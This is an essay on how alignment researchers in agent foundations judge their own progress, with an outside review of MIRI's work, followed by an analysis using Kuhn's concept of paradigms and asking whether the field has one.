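One commenter thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Conceptual progress can also come suddenly, as it did for Einstein in 1905, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from a slow decade. But if past progress is such a poor guide to future progress, a good decade would not be very reassuring either.

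In December, MIRI (2024) repeated that research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone asked which of its projects had been great successes. A staff member, giving a personal opinion, said that the agent foundations team felt like "a slam dunk at the time". They said the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. They thought the later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

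This praise is compatible with calling the progress "too slow". It is based on the team's influence on other people's thinking and on whether funding the team was a good decision given what MIRI knew then, and neither depends on whether the theory arrives in time.

### Kosoy: good progress per hour

Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that progress had been "pretty good" for the hours invested and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole programme, though most of the work was still ahead. She was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

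She planned to speed up the work by recruiting. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an existing alignment programme doesn't help much, and she replied that hers had many problems that people could work on in parallel. If the remaining work took 90 person-years and could be divided perfectly, going from three researchers to 30 would cut the time needed from 30 years to three.

Kosoy's team was still small when she wrote *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated later request for funding. The team had two members, had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The request raised nothing on the site where she posted it. She does not rate the programme's progress in it, though she lists an unsuccessful choice of research direction among the ways the project could fail. Its topics include traps and the grain of truth problem, both of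 which she had called obstacles in 2023. Her papers of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of progress.

### Wentworth: theory ahead of practice

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. Garrabrant then argued that MIRI had been aiming at nearly the same target, so Wentworth should take its lack of progress at least as seriously as if it had worked on exactly his problem for half as long. MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers in agent foundations over a decade, so this amounts to about 20 person-years of work on Wentworth's problem without success.

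Garrabrant did not consider this a very large reason for doubt, and he endorsed Wentworth's programme. Wentworth replied that for most of its history MIRI had not made the general theory of agency its main aim. Even if Garrabrant was right about the aim, 20 unsuccessful person-years should worry somebody who expected the theory to take 10, but mean little to somebody who expected it to take 500.

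John Wentworth also had a more hopeful private estimate, based on how fast the work seemed to be going. He expected to need about eight years, three for the core concepts and five to make the theory work in practice. A year later he reported that the plan was going "pretty well" and was roughly on schedule. Theory had gone faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but the difference was still too small to worry him much.

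He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but this "basically didn't happen". Attempts to calculate these abstractions in the Game of Life failed, but a more limited version of the calculation worked quite well on a small image-generating network.

In 2023 Wentworth restated the plan from the beginning. His December 2024 update was gloomier. He and Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would, for example, move one person's head by changing natural latents inside a network. The editor did not work very well, they learned little from it, and they now considered the project a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics had produced nothing notable.

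He had also largely stopped hoping that alignment researchers would soon settle on a shared approach, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell had estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. Even so, he thought their results were far better than he would have expected in 2020 from only two people.

In his 2025 update, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold but described the search for the next one as wide open. He had estimated in 2021 that the core concepts would be in place about a year before this update. He had always expected the work to take longer than that estimate, so missing it is only mild evidence against the plan. One commenter thought he was making far too little progress for his stated hopes, and attributed this to his trying to jump from a few examples straight to a general theory.

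### Altair: no result in three years

Altair's self-assessment is the harshest. "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result," he wrote in early 2025 in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. He had paid four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work, and they had written explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts on ideas they had not yet formalised.

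None of this had led to a paper. Altair thought a more skilled writer might have got papers out of the material, but that those papers would mostly have wasted readers' time. He aims for results and would happily turn them into papers afterwards, though he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would also produce more results. By his standard, a clearer understanding of other people's theorems is useful preparation but does not count as a result.

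The group has done better since. Dovetail (2025) announced a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency to expand the team. The talks at the end of the next fellowship included Cifuentes's extension of the theorem that capable agents contain world models. This extension meets Altair's standard.

### An outside rating of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder where Dewey worked, arranged an unusually thorough outside review before deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked for five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four were papers or drafts. Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of these, and it also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

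The outside reviewers judged whether the results were new, difficult and important. The advisers also considered whether they would reduce the risks from AI.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clearest exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about proof software that can reason about itself. An unfinished draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

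Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Later events have supported this doubt, since developers still rely on deep learning. The organization gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

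MIRI (2016) called the anonymized reviews of three of its papers "generally negative". Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms in a detailed reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He agreed with nearly all of a review that found one paper added very little to what was already known.

His main objection was that the reviewers had judged two papers separately when what mattered was how they fitted together. One paper gave a way to respect logical relations, such as the fact that two statements can't both be true, and the other gave a way to learn patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest methods for each turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen.

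Soares also thought some reviewers expected practical algorithms, while MIRI was still looking for any computable method. But he thought most of the disagreement with the advisers came from two larger questions: how hard it is to align an AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI people build first.

Yudkowsky had rejected the reviewers' standard before they started. He wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like "progress in conceptual clarity". He expected the most useful ideas to be so simple at their core that reviewers would believe they could have thought of them, and he thought a difficult proof would often mean that MIRI was still confused. He may be right, but his view makes success hard to recognise, because reviewers would react the same way to a trivial idea.

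Soares had also predicted the reviews. For three of the four papers, he thought the most likely outside verdict was "meh". He gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it impressed its outside reviewer the most. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found several problems in a proof and thought fixing them would take considerable effort. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

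Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the bad reviews were only weak evidence that it had made none, since they were likely either way. A good review would be more informative, and MIRI later received one when a leading machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

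MIRI gave its work on logical uncertainty the top score in both 2015 and 2016, the years the reviewers covered. Its ratings differed from Open Philanthropy's partly because MIRI based its scores on its best results, while Open Philanthropy estimated total output. Open Philanthropy also had the least outside help in evaluating the best result.

### Does optimism follow the standard?

Researchers' ratings of their own progress depend largely on the standard they use, so the same person often gives different ratings. Kosoy was more confident that her programme would succeed than that it would succeed in time. In 2024 Wentworth was pleased with what two people had achieved but thought they were not on track. Garrabrant helped score MIRI's research, which got as high as 5, and later referred to MIRI's lack of progress. The scores were for a year's best results, whereas his later comment was about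 how far MIRI had got towards a general theory.

The choice of standard does not explain all the differences in their ratings. Wentworth answered nearly the same question in 2021 and 2024, whether things would turn out well in time, but he became more pessimistic because alignment researchers had not come together as he had hoped. MIRI's leaders are also much more pessimistic than Kosoy, though they ask the same question about time.

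Researchers may also choose a standard because their work does well by it. Someone with several theorems and no applications, for example, has a reason to measure progress by theorems. Choosing a standard this way is harder after committing to a target. Wentworth had set a date for having working algorithms, so he had to report that he missed it, even in a year when he thought the theory was going well.

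Researchers have a reason to sound hopeful when they need money or recruits. Kosoy wrote her 2023 assessment partly to attract more people to the programme, and the MIRI staff member was answering a question about why anyone should donate. Altair was also applying for grants when he wrote that he had no result, and his statement is more credible because it could have cost him money. Soares risked less in 2020, when MIRI said its funding was good and it was not running a fundraiser that winter.

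People who leave a line of research no longer need grants for it, so they can be more frank about its failures. But they may find it more comfortable to believe that nobody could have finished in time than that they chose the wrong approach. MIRI's case for its new strategy also depends partly on research being too slow, since an international halt to AI development would be less necessary if theorists were about to solve alignment. When MIRI repeated in December 2024 that research was too slow, it was also inviting donations for the new strategy and did not know whether its old funders would support it.

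Outsiders can allow for these motives more easily when the work is public. Anyone can read *Logical Induction* and decide whether it deserved a 5. Outsiders mostly have to take Soares's word that the private project largely failed.

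## What did Kuhn mean by a paradigm, and why do shared standards mark one?

Researchers who theorise about agents can largely choose the standards they use to judge their own work. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought researchers in a mature science rarely have this choice, because they all learn their standards from the same few successes. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called such a success a paradigm. A paradigm has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

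Kuhn called the work done under a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw has rules as well as a solution, so someone who scatters the pieces into a prettier picture has not solved it. Astronomers in the 18th century failed for decades to derive the Moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravity at short distances. Kuhn thought that changing the law would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Scientists as a group kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found how to apply it successfully.

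An important problem is not always a puzzle in this sense. Kuhn's examples are curing cancer and designing a lasting peace, which may have no solution. He compares such problems to a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes.

### Solved problems that people imitate

Kuhn used "paradigm" so loosely that Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of it. Her paper appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn separated two main senses. The broad sense, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, covers everything that accounts for a community's agreement. It includes laws such as f = ma, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as a preference for accurate predictions. The narrow sense covers one part of the matrix, the exemplars, which are concrete solved problems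 that students learn to imitate.

Exemplars teach students how to apply a law. Someone who has memorised f = ma still has to turn it into

m·g = m·d²s/dt²

for a stone that has fallen a distance s, and into

m·g·sin θ = −m·l·d²θ/dt²

for a pendulum of length l at an angle θ. (Here m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is time.) Students often understand a chapter perfectly and then can't do the exercises at the end. According to Kuhn, they usually get past this by seeing that a new problem is like one they have already solved.

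Researchers also solve new problems by treating them like ones already solved. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he saw a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by treating it as many tiny ones joined together. Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to particles of water to work out how fast water flows out of a tank.

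Scientists can share an exemplar, such as a problem they all accept that Newton or Maxwell solved, and still disagree about what makes the solution a lasting one. In the early 19th century, chemists used the same laws about the proportions in which elements combine while arguing fiercely about whether atoms exist. So a community's shared standards may consist mostly of an ability to recognise a solution, and those standards may be impossible to write down completely.

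### Was gravity an explanation?

Kuhn also thought that a new paradigm changes which problems and solutions are legitimate. One of his main examples is the dispute over gravity.

By the late 17th century, most physical scientists thought that a proper explanation had to describe particles pushing against each other. Saying that a stone falls because of its nature seemed as empty as the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's play. Newton then proposed that all pieces of matter attract each other, even across empty space, but he had no mechanism to explain it. Huygens accepted that the force on the planets weakens with the square of the distance but thought the idea of attraction was absurd.

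Newton and many of his successors looked for a mechanism behind gravity, while others rejected his theory because it lacked one. According to Kuhn, scientists needed the theory but could not make it fit the old standard, so by about 1750 almost all of them had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter that they no longer had to explain.

The new standard led to discoveries because researchers could now study, without ridicule, electrical forces that act at a distance. This helped them recognise that a charged object can affect the charge in another object without touching it, which was the key to Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electricity. But Kuhn denies that scientists had simply moved to a higher standard. Einstein later explained gravitational attraction, so in this respect physicists returned to something like the old demand for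 an explanation.

Huygens already agreed with Newton's followers about much of the mathematics, so more accurate calculations of orbits could not have settled their dispute. Kuhn says that when two schools disagree about what counts as a problem and a solution, they "talk through each other". Each can show that its approach more or less meets its own criteria. The outcome was still not arbitrary, because Newton's theory was so useful that it eventually won over a community whose original standard it failed to meet.

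### Life before a paradigm

Before Newton, rival schools held different theories of light. Some thought light consisted of particles coming from objects, while others thought something came out of the eye. Each school emphasised the observations that its theory explained best. Writers on optics could take no common beliefs for granted, so each felt forced to start again from first principles, and in their books they argued with other schools as much as they investigated nature.

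These schools had no agreed way to decide that one of them was wrong. If an observation didn't fit, a school could add a special assumption or leave the matter for later, and no common set of methods or phenomena obliged it to do more. Kuhn thinks progress in such a period is hard to see except within a school. He makes a similar point about philosophy, where Aristotelians may have made plenty of progress by their own standards, even though people cite their continued existence as evidence that the field has made none.

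In the early 18th century, there were nearly as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of electricity as a fluid, and some of its members tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar in the 1740s. Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory, though the theory could not fully explain why two negatively charged objects repel each other. Researchers then stopped debating the foundations and increasingly wrote articles for other specialists.

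From 1759 they argued about whether electricity was one fluid or two, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides kept using the theory. So a field with an unresolved dispute can still have a paradigm. It matters more whether the dispute prevents people from building on each other's work.

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn dropped the idea that early schools have no paradigms. He now thought that they have them, and that a maturing field acquires a different kind, which identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to solving them and assures clever researchers that they can succeed. On this later account, "pre-paradigmatic" is misleading if taken literally.

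### Shared values, different verdicts

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice between theories to mob psychology. He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists share at least five criteria. A good theory is accurate, is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, covers more than it was designed to explain, is simple, and leads to new findings.

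These criteria are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the accepted explanation of why stones fall. It was no simpler for calculating a planet's position, which took about as much work in either system, but it was simpler for roughly explaining the planets' movements, which took one circle per planet instead of Ptolemy's two.

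Samir Okasha has argued that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought. Suppose the criteria rank three theories as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote of the criteria produces no winner. Okasha applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which implies that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can always combine such rankings into one. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes this as a threat to the rationality of science. The threat is smaller if scientists can also judge how much more accurate or simple one theory is than another, because Arrow's theorem uses only the order in which each criterion ranks the theories.

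Kuhn called his criteria values, and thought it useful that people apply them differently. If every scientist treated each unexpected result as a crisis, science would stop, but if none ever did, there would be few or no revolutions, in which a new paradigm replaces an old one. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose the criteria freely. People can agree to disagree about values in a way they can't about facts, since at least one side of a factual disagreement is wrong.

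Shared standards are therefore not as simple a sign of a paradigm as they seem. Two researchers who both care about accuracy and simplicity may still reach opposite verdicts on the same theory. Their disagreement is milder than one over whether a theory needs to make accurate predictions at all.

### No paradigm, or too many?

Masterman thought Kuhn had confused two states of a field. In non-paradigm science, people collect whatever facts are easy to get, interpret them in different ways and argue about fundamentals, so their work is hard to tell apart from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, several groups each solve puzzles with a technique that works. But each technique covers only a small part of the subject, and the groups' definitions clash, so the field as a whole does not advance for long. She thought psychology and the social and information sciences were in this second state.

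Both states have rival schools and incompatible standards, so an observer has to tell them apart by checking whether each group solves puzzles of its own. If the groups do, Masterman counts each one as doing full science. She expected the split between such groups to end when somebody found a deeper paradigm that absorbed the others or made them collapse. She also warned that researchers can start imitating each other before anyone has checked that the technique suits the subject. The resulting agreement would look like a paradigm but wouldn't be worth much.

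The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Kuhn made paradigms too much like package deals, in which theories, methods and aims all change together. If they did, nobody could justify the change, because each set of methods would favour its own theory. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* calls several of Laudan's criticisms of this view excellent.

Laudan thought scientists could change one part of a paradigm at a time and use the other parts to justify the change. Many 18th-century followers of Newton disapproved of theories about things nobody could observe. But some theories of invisible fluids and ethers were successful, and by the 19th century leading writers on scientific method had come to accept such theories if they predicted surprising facts. The method changed while much else stayed the same. If Laudan is right, researchers with different standards may have enough in common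 to argue productively about those standards.

Imre Lakatos, who co-edited the book that contains Masterman's paper, proposed a test that does not depend on agreement. Members of a research programme protect its core assumptions and adjust their other assumptions when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which succeed. It is degenerating if its members only explain away facts that other people have found. In one of Lakatos's examples, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in about 1758, and it did.

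The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* sums up the three accounts as consensus for Kuhn, novel predictions for Lakatos and solved problems for Laudan. A small programme could do well on Lakatos's test even if nobody outside it agreed with its standards.

### What alignment writers mean by the word

People who work on alignment often call it pre-paradigmatic, but they draw different lessons. Wentworth has argued that researchers in such a field have to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts, tools and strategy, because nobody else shares them. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. In Kwa's reading, a paradigm wins by solving problems that every school already finds acute. He advises researchers to find out which problems other groups consider important and then solve them in their own way.

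Kwa's reading fits Franklin, whose explanation of the Leyden jar impressed people who had started from other theories. It fits Newton less well. He solved orbital problems that everybody recognised, but not the one his critics cared about most, which many scientists later stopped regarding as a problem.

Adam Shimi compares alignment with complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computational task requires. A complexity theorist can read a stranger's paper and recognise the type of result, such as a new algorithm or a proof that every algorithm for a task needs at least a certain amount of time. Their training also teaches them how results of each type fit together. Someone reading a new alignment post often has to guess where it belongs from the author's name and a few keywords.

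Shimi still doesn't want all of alignment to adopt one paradigm. A paradigm for the study of agency might take decades to become useful, and a fixed definition of the alignment problem might leave out something important. He would rather have several paradigms for what future AI will be like and what it means for AI to behave well, and have researchers state which ones each proposed solution assumes. For instance, logical induction is a proposed solution if the AI is an embedded agent and good behaviour includes handling logical uncertainty sensibly.

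Another objection is that Kuhn mainly describes fields that aim at discovery, whereas alignment researchers want to build a superintelligence that is good for humanity. One critic argues that they mostly agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it, so the Apollo programme would be a better model than a scientific revolution. The critic also points out that Kuhn's ideas have little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies.

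Kuhn would have accepted part of this. He exempted medicine, technology and law from some of his generalisations because they exist mainly to meet a social need. He also noted that engineers must often work on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools to solve them. An essay on design adds that several engineering paradigms can coexist without any crisis, as those for cars and locomotives do.

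But the comparison with Apollo works only if alignment researchers share standards for judging progress, and they may not. Apollo's engineers could calculate a path to the Moon because physicists had long agreed on the laws of motion, and they also had agreed ways of testing an engine. People who share a final goal can still disagree about whether a particular theorem or experiment brings them closer to it.

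Researchers could also agree on what counts as progress and be wrong. One forum writer suggests taking results from several years ago and comparing which ones researchers now regard as progress with what people thought of them at the time. If the two match poorly, the community's early agreement was a poor guide to progress.

### Three questions for any field

Kuhn's account suggests three questions to ask about a field:

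- Are there shared exemplars? Newcomers to different groups should learn from some of the same solved problems and be able to use them as models for new work.
- Are there shared problems? Members of one group should be able to name an unsolved problem that the other groups would also be impressed to see solved.
- Are there agreed ways to judge a solution? Rivals should usually be able to say in advance what result would count as success or failure, and accept the verdict when it goes against them.

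## Do divergent standards show that there is no single paradigm?

According to Kuhn, scientists who learn a paradigm learn its theories, methods and standards together, so groups that judge work by different standards would seem to lack a common paradigm. But only some differences over standards stop one group from building on another's work.

### What do the programmes share?

Newcomers to the theory of agents don't all learn from the same solved problems. In *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, Altair warns somebody interested in tutoring on AI alignment that it would be more like paying people for their opinions, because the subject has no objective curriculum. One person replied that the main arguments about the difficulty of alignment form a curriculum. Another thought many of the relevant skills and facts were fairly objective, but agreed that there is no consensus on what a solution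 might look like. An exemplar is supposed to provide that consensus.

Theorists admire some of the same successes from outside the field, especially Turing's and Shannon's. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel adds Euclid's work. He thinks Euclid's system of proofs had almost no direct application, but inspired Descartes, Newton and Kant by showing what theoretical progress could look like. Physics students work through exercises modelled on Newton's solutions, but no similar exercises lead from Turing's model of a clerk computing by hand to an AI that accepts correction.

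Some programmes have their own exemplars. Researchers who study belief geometry reuse one procedure, calculating an ideal observer's beliefs and then looking for them in a network's activations. Occasionally one group builds on another's exemplar, as when Cifuentes at Dovetail extended Google DeepMind's theorem about world models.

Researchers agree more about problems. Dovetail thinks they broadly agree on a cluster of problems for which agent foundations needs a paradigm, even though they lack common concepts and methods. But people can agree that a topic matters without agreeing on what would resolve it. In *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, Wentworth argues that a problem is properly defined only if anyone who understands it could recognise a solution. In 2020 he thought that 50 researchers, if asked, would probably disagree about whether a given proposal solved a problem about embedded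 agents, though MIRI's series of posts on embedded agency had brought researchers much closer to agreement.

ARC's challenge to explain a network with 432 parameters would pass this test easily. A solution would impress people who want to understand trained networks, but it wouldn't provide the definition of an agent that Altair wants. Wentworth also warns that the problems easiest to explain may bring the most prestige, whether or not they are the most valuable.

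Researchers agree much more about whether a result is correct than about whether it matters. When Gillen and Harwood found a mistake in a proof about natural latents, Lorell replaced the proof without anyone having to settle what the theory was for.

### Six results, four standards

The table rates six results against four standards: proof, prediction, clearer concepts and practical use. In the theorem column, "met" means somebody has proved the theorem and the programme has given a reason why it matters for safety.

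| Result | Theorem | Prediction about trained networks | Change of concepts | Tool for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian regret bound | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Logical induction | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Natural latents | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Belief-state geometry | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
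| ARC's estimate for random networks | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |

No result fully meets more than one standard, and none fully meets the standard for a tool. This doesn't yet show that the programmes disagree, because the table could look the same if everyone wanted a theory that met all four standards and each group had finished a different part. Wentworth, for example, requires both proof and experiment, so natural latents are unfinished by his own test. Cells that researchers would mark differently are better evidence of disagreement.

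Kosoy has good reason to mark the regret-bound theorem "met". Someone who also accepts the whole proof but mainly fears an irreversible loss of human control might mark it "not met", because the theorem limits any irreversible mistake to a single episode.

Logical induction shows that a solution can be good without founding a paradigm. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Altair argued that stating problems is not enough to create a paradigm. Solutions create one by bringing new concepts and methods, which a community adopts when it accepts the solution. He thought logical induction had "nailed" an important open problem, but that people didn't seem able to use its methods for further progress. He might therefore mark its change of concepts "met" and still not count it as an exemplar. However, Oesterheld's theory of rational decisions suggests that later work can use some of its ideas.

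Few people on either side would choose "partly met" as a compromise verdict on FDT. Its supporters can point out that the same rule recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in the termite case. Schwarz thinks a theory that gives such bad advice about blackmail has not clarified anything. They disagree about what a theory of rational choice should do, so working out more cases won't resolve the dispute.

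The belief-geometry experiments met the prediction standard on small networks trained on artificial data. Altair could accept this and still doubt that the result helps with a theory of agents, because the processes that generated the data had no goals. ARC's estimate is rated only "partly met" for prediction because its networks were untrained. It is rated "not met" for concepts, but ARC would not mind, since it never meant people to read its explanations.

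Most of these disputes are about which problems are worth solving. Kuhn thought that debates between paradigms always involve this question, because no paradigm solves all its own problems and no two leave exactly the same ones unsolved.

### "Like, I dunno, maybe 3"

Wentworth seems to think the field has no good paradigm yet. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which its author asked him whether natural abstractions were a good paradigm. He said no, but thought they would probably lead to a paradigm closer to the right one, which he guessed was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

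This is a casual remark that someone else remembered months later, so the number deserves little weight. The author was unsure about another conversation in the same post, and Ryan Greenblatt, who supposedly took part in it, didn't remember it. Wentworth's answer about natural abstractions is more informative, because he denied that his own programme was the paradigm everyone needed.

The half-remembered conversation was about another standard, whether a line of research will lead to better ones. Greenblatt was probably defending AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. He thought it could help fairly soon. Wentworth reportedly objected that it covered a manageable part of the problem and was unlikely to open up new paradigms. A theorist who cares most about this standard could reasonably prefer an unfinished theory to a working tool. The standard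 is also easy to abuse, because one can always hope that a theory will lead to something better.

A commenter on the post argued that agreed problems establish a paradigm. In this view, individual scientists may follow whatever seems to increase their understanding, but groups need something external to agree on. People can agree that a machine doesn't work long before they agree on what the machine is. When somebody gets it working, even those who dislike that person's concepts have to admit that it works. The commenter allowed that a group's shared problem can be confusion, and that one idea can end it for everybody, as Turing's definition of computation did. But this is uncommon, because people often think about a subject in very different terms.

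If somebody had solved a problem that every group recognised, the groups might have adopted that person's standards along with the solution, as physicists eventually did with Newton's. None of the six results has had this effect on all the groups, which is better evidence against a single paradigm than their different standards are.

### Could one paradigm contain these differences?

Scientists can share standards and still weigh them differently. In Kuhn's example from 18th-century chemistry, the oxygen theory explained how weights change in chemical reactions. The rival theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so a chemist who valued accuracy could choose either.

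This example weakens the argument from different standards, but it doesn't support the claim that a common paradigm exists. The chemists all valued accuracy and still had rival paradigms. Theorists of agents could likewise all value proof, prediction, clarity and usefulness without sharing a paradigm.

Modern physics is a better example of different tests within one paradigm. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft showed that theories of the type physicists now use for the weak nuclear force give sensible finite answers, which theorists needed to know before they could rely on them. Experimenters had a different test for the Higgs boson, a particle that the theory predicts. They announced its discovery in 2012, after finding a signal so strong that random noise alone would have produced one like it only about once in 3.5 million tries. Theorists accepted the experimenters' test, and would have had to change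 the theory if the particle had not existed.

By this comparison, researchers in one paradigm can use different tests as long as they accept unfavorable results from each other's tests. Kosoy largely does, since she wants scaled-down models and interpretability tools to support her theory before anyone builds a powerful AI with it. Part of her disagreement with people who start from experiments is therefore about whether proof or testing should come first. Altair also expects to check his theory against reality eventually.

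Other disagreements remain even if we allow for timing. Supporters and critics of FDT have not agreed on any result that would refute it. If ARC found a way to predict catastrophes using explanations that nobody could read, it would have succeeded by its own standard, but MIRI's researchers might be as confused about agency as before. Each group could reasonably regard the other's result as an answer to a different question.

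Different standards are only weak evidence that there is no single paradigm. They become stronger evidence when one group can fail another's test without having a reason to change its own theory.

### Is expected utility already the paradigm?

One commenter on *We are confused about agency* denied that the theory of agency is pre-paradigmatic. In the commenter's view, its paradigm is expected utility maximisation, and the confusions are anomalies, meaning problems that resist its methods. The commenter thinks researchers should study the clearest anomalies as clues to a better theory, whereas Wyeth wants them to choose the confusions that matter for safety.

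Expected utility has something like a standard exemplar. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument that advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose a person has juice, and prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. They will pay a penny to swap the juice for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice, which leaves them with what they started with, minus three pennies.

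The argument doesn't show that every agent that avoids such losses maximises a single utility function. Suppose a couple change their holiday booking only if both prefer the new one. One prefers the beach and the other the mountains, so they won't swap either for the other. Both would like £10 off the beach holiday, but the discount wouldn't change which destination either prefers. A single utility function that explained their refusals would have to rate the mountains equal to the beach holiday at both prices. It would therefore rate the two prices equally, but the couple prefer the discount. No series of swaps can lead them back to a booking they gave up, because both must prefer each new booking to the last. Wentworth has proposed modelling some agents as groups of subagents, for much the same reason.

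Three of the results in the table fit the commenter's reading well. The standard theory assumes that one of an agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly and that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require the first assumption, and logical induction doesn't require the second. The standard theory also leaves open which probabilities to use when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, and FDT is an attempt to settle that. But belief geometry and ARC's estimate don't start from a failure of expected utility, and a network can track beliefs without having a utility function. So expected utility is at most the paradigm for part of this work.

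Wyeth thinks different aspects of agency may need different paradigms. A commenter replied that a theory of agents with limited computing power should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear, much as a new theory in physics recovers the old one where the old one worked. Wyeth answered, rightly it seems, that a neat theory of limited agents would behave this way if it existed, but that this doesn't show there is one.

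Kuhn argues that a new theory can recover an old theory's results while changing the meaning of its terms. Einstein's equations give almost the same results as Newton's at low speeds, but mass can turn into energy in Einstein's theory, whereas it is always conserved in Newton's. Similarly, a new theory of agents might match expected utility theory in simple cases while using "utility" or "choice" in a different sense, so people who thought they were repairing the old paradigm could end up replacing it.

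### Can a partly mathematical field have a paradigm?

Altair has doubts about the word "paradigm" because his subject mixes science and mathematics. He writes in the opening of *Agent foundations* that correct new predictions validate a scientific theory, while mathematicians can prove theorems that need not reflect reality. Agent foundations fits neither description well, so Altair and Elizabeth discussed chaos theory, which is also partly mathematical and applies to real systems.

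A simple rule shows what chaos is. We take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop anything before the decimal point, and repeat. If we start from 0.1 and 0.1001, the two sequences reach about 0.40 and 0.50 after ten steps. A few steps later, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Measuring the starting number 1,000 times more precisely gives only about ten more steps of useful prediction, because the error doubles at each step.

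Elizabeth defines a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people thought were unrelated. Newton explained both falling apples and the Moon's orbit, and plate tectonics explained both mountains and magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Chaos theory interested her because it might do the same for weather, eye movements and dripping taps. Altair thought the concept of chaos helps people understand which systems they can expect to predict, more than it improves the predictions themselves. He suggested this is why nobody tries to forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

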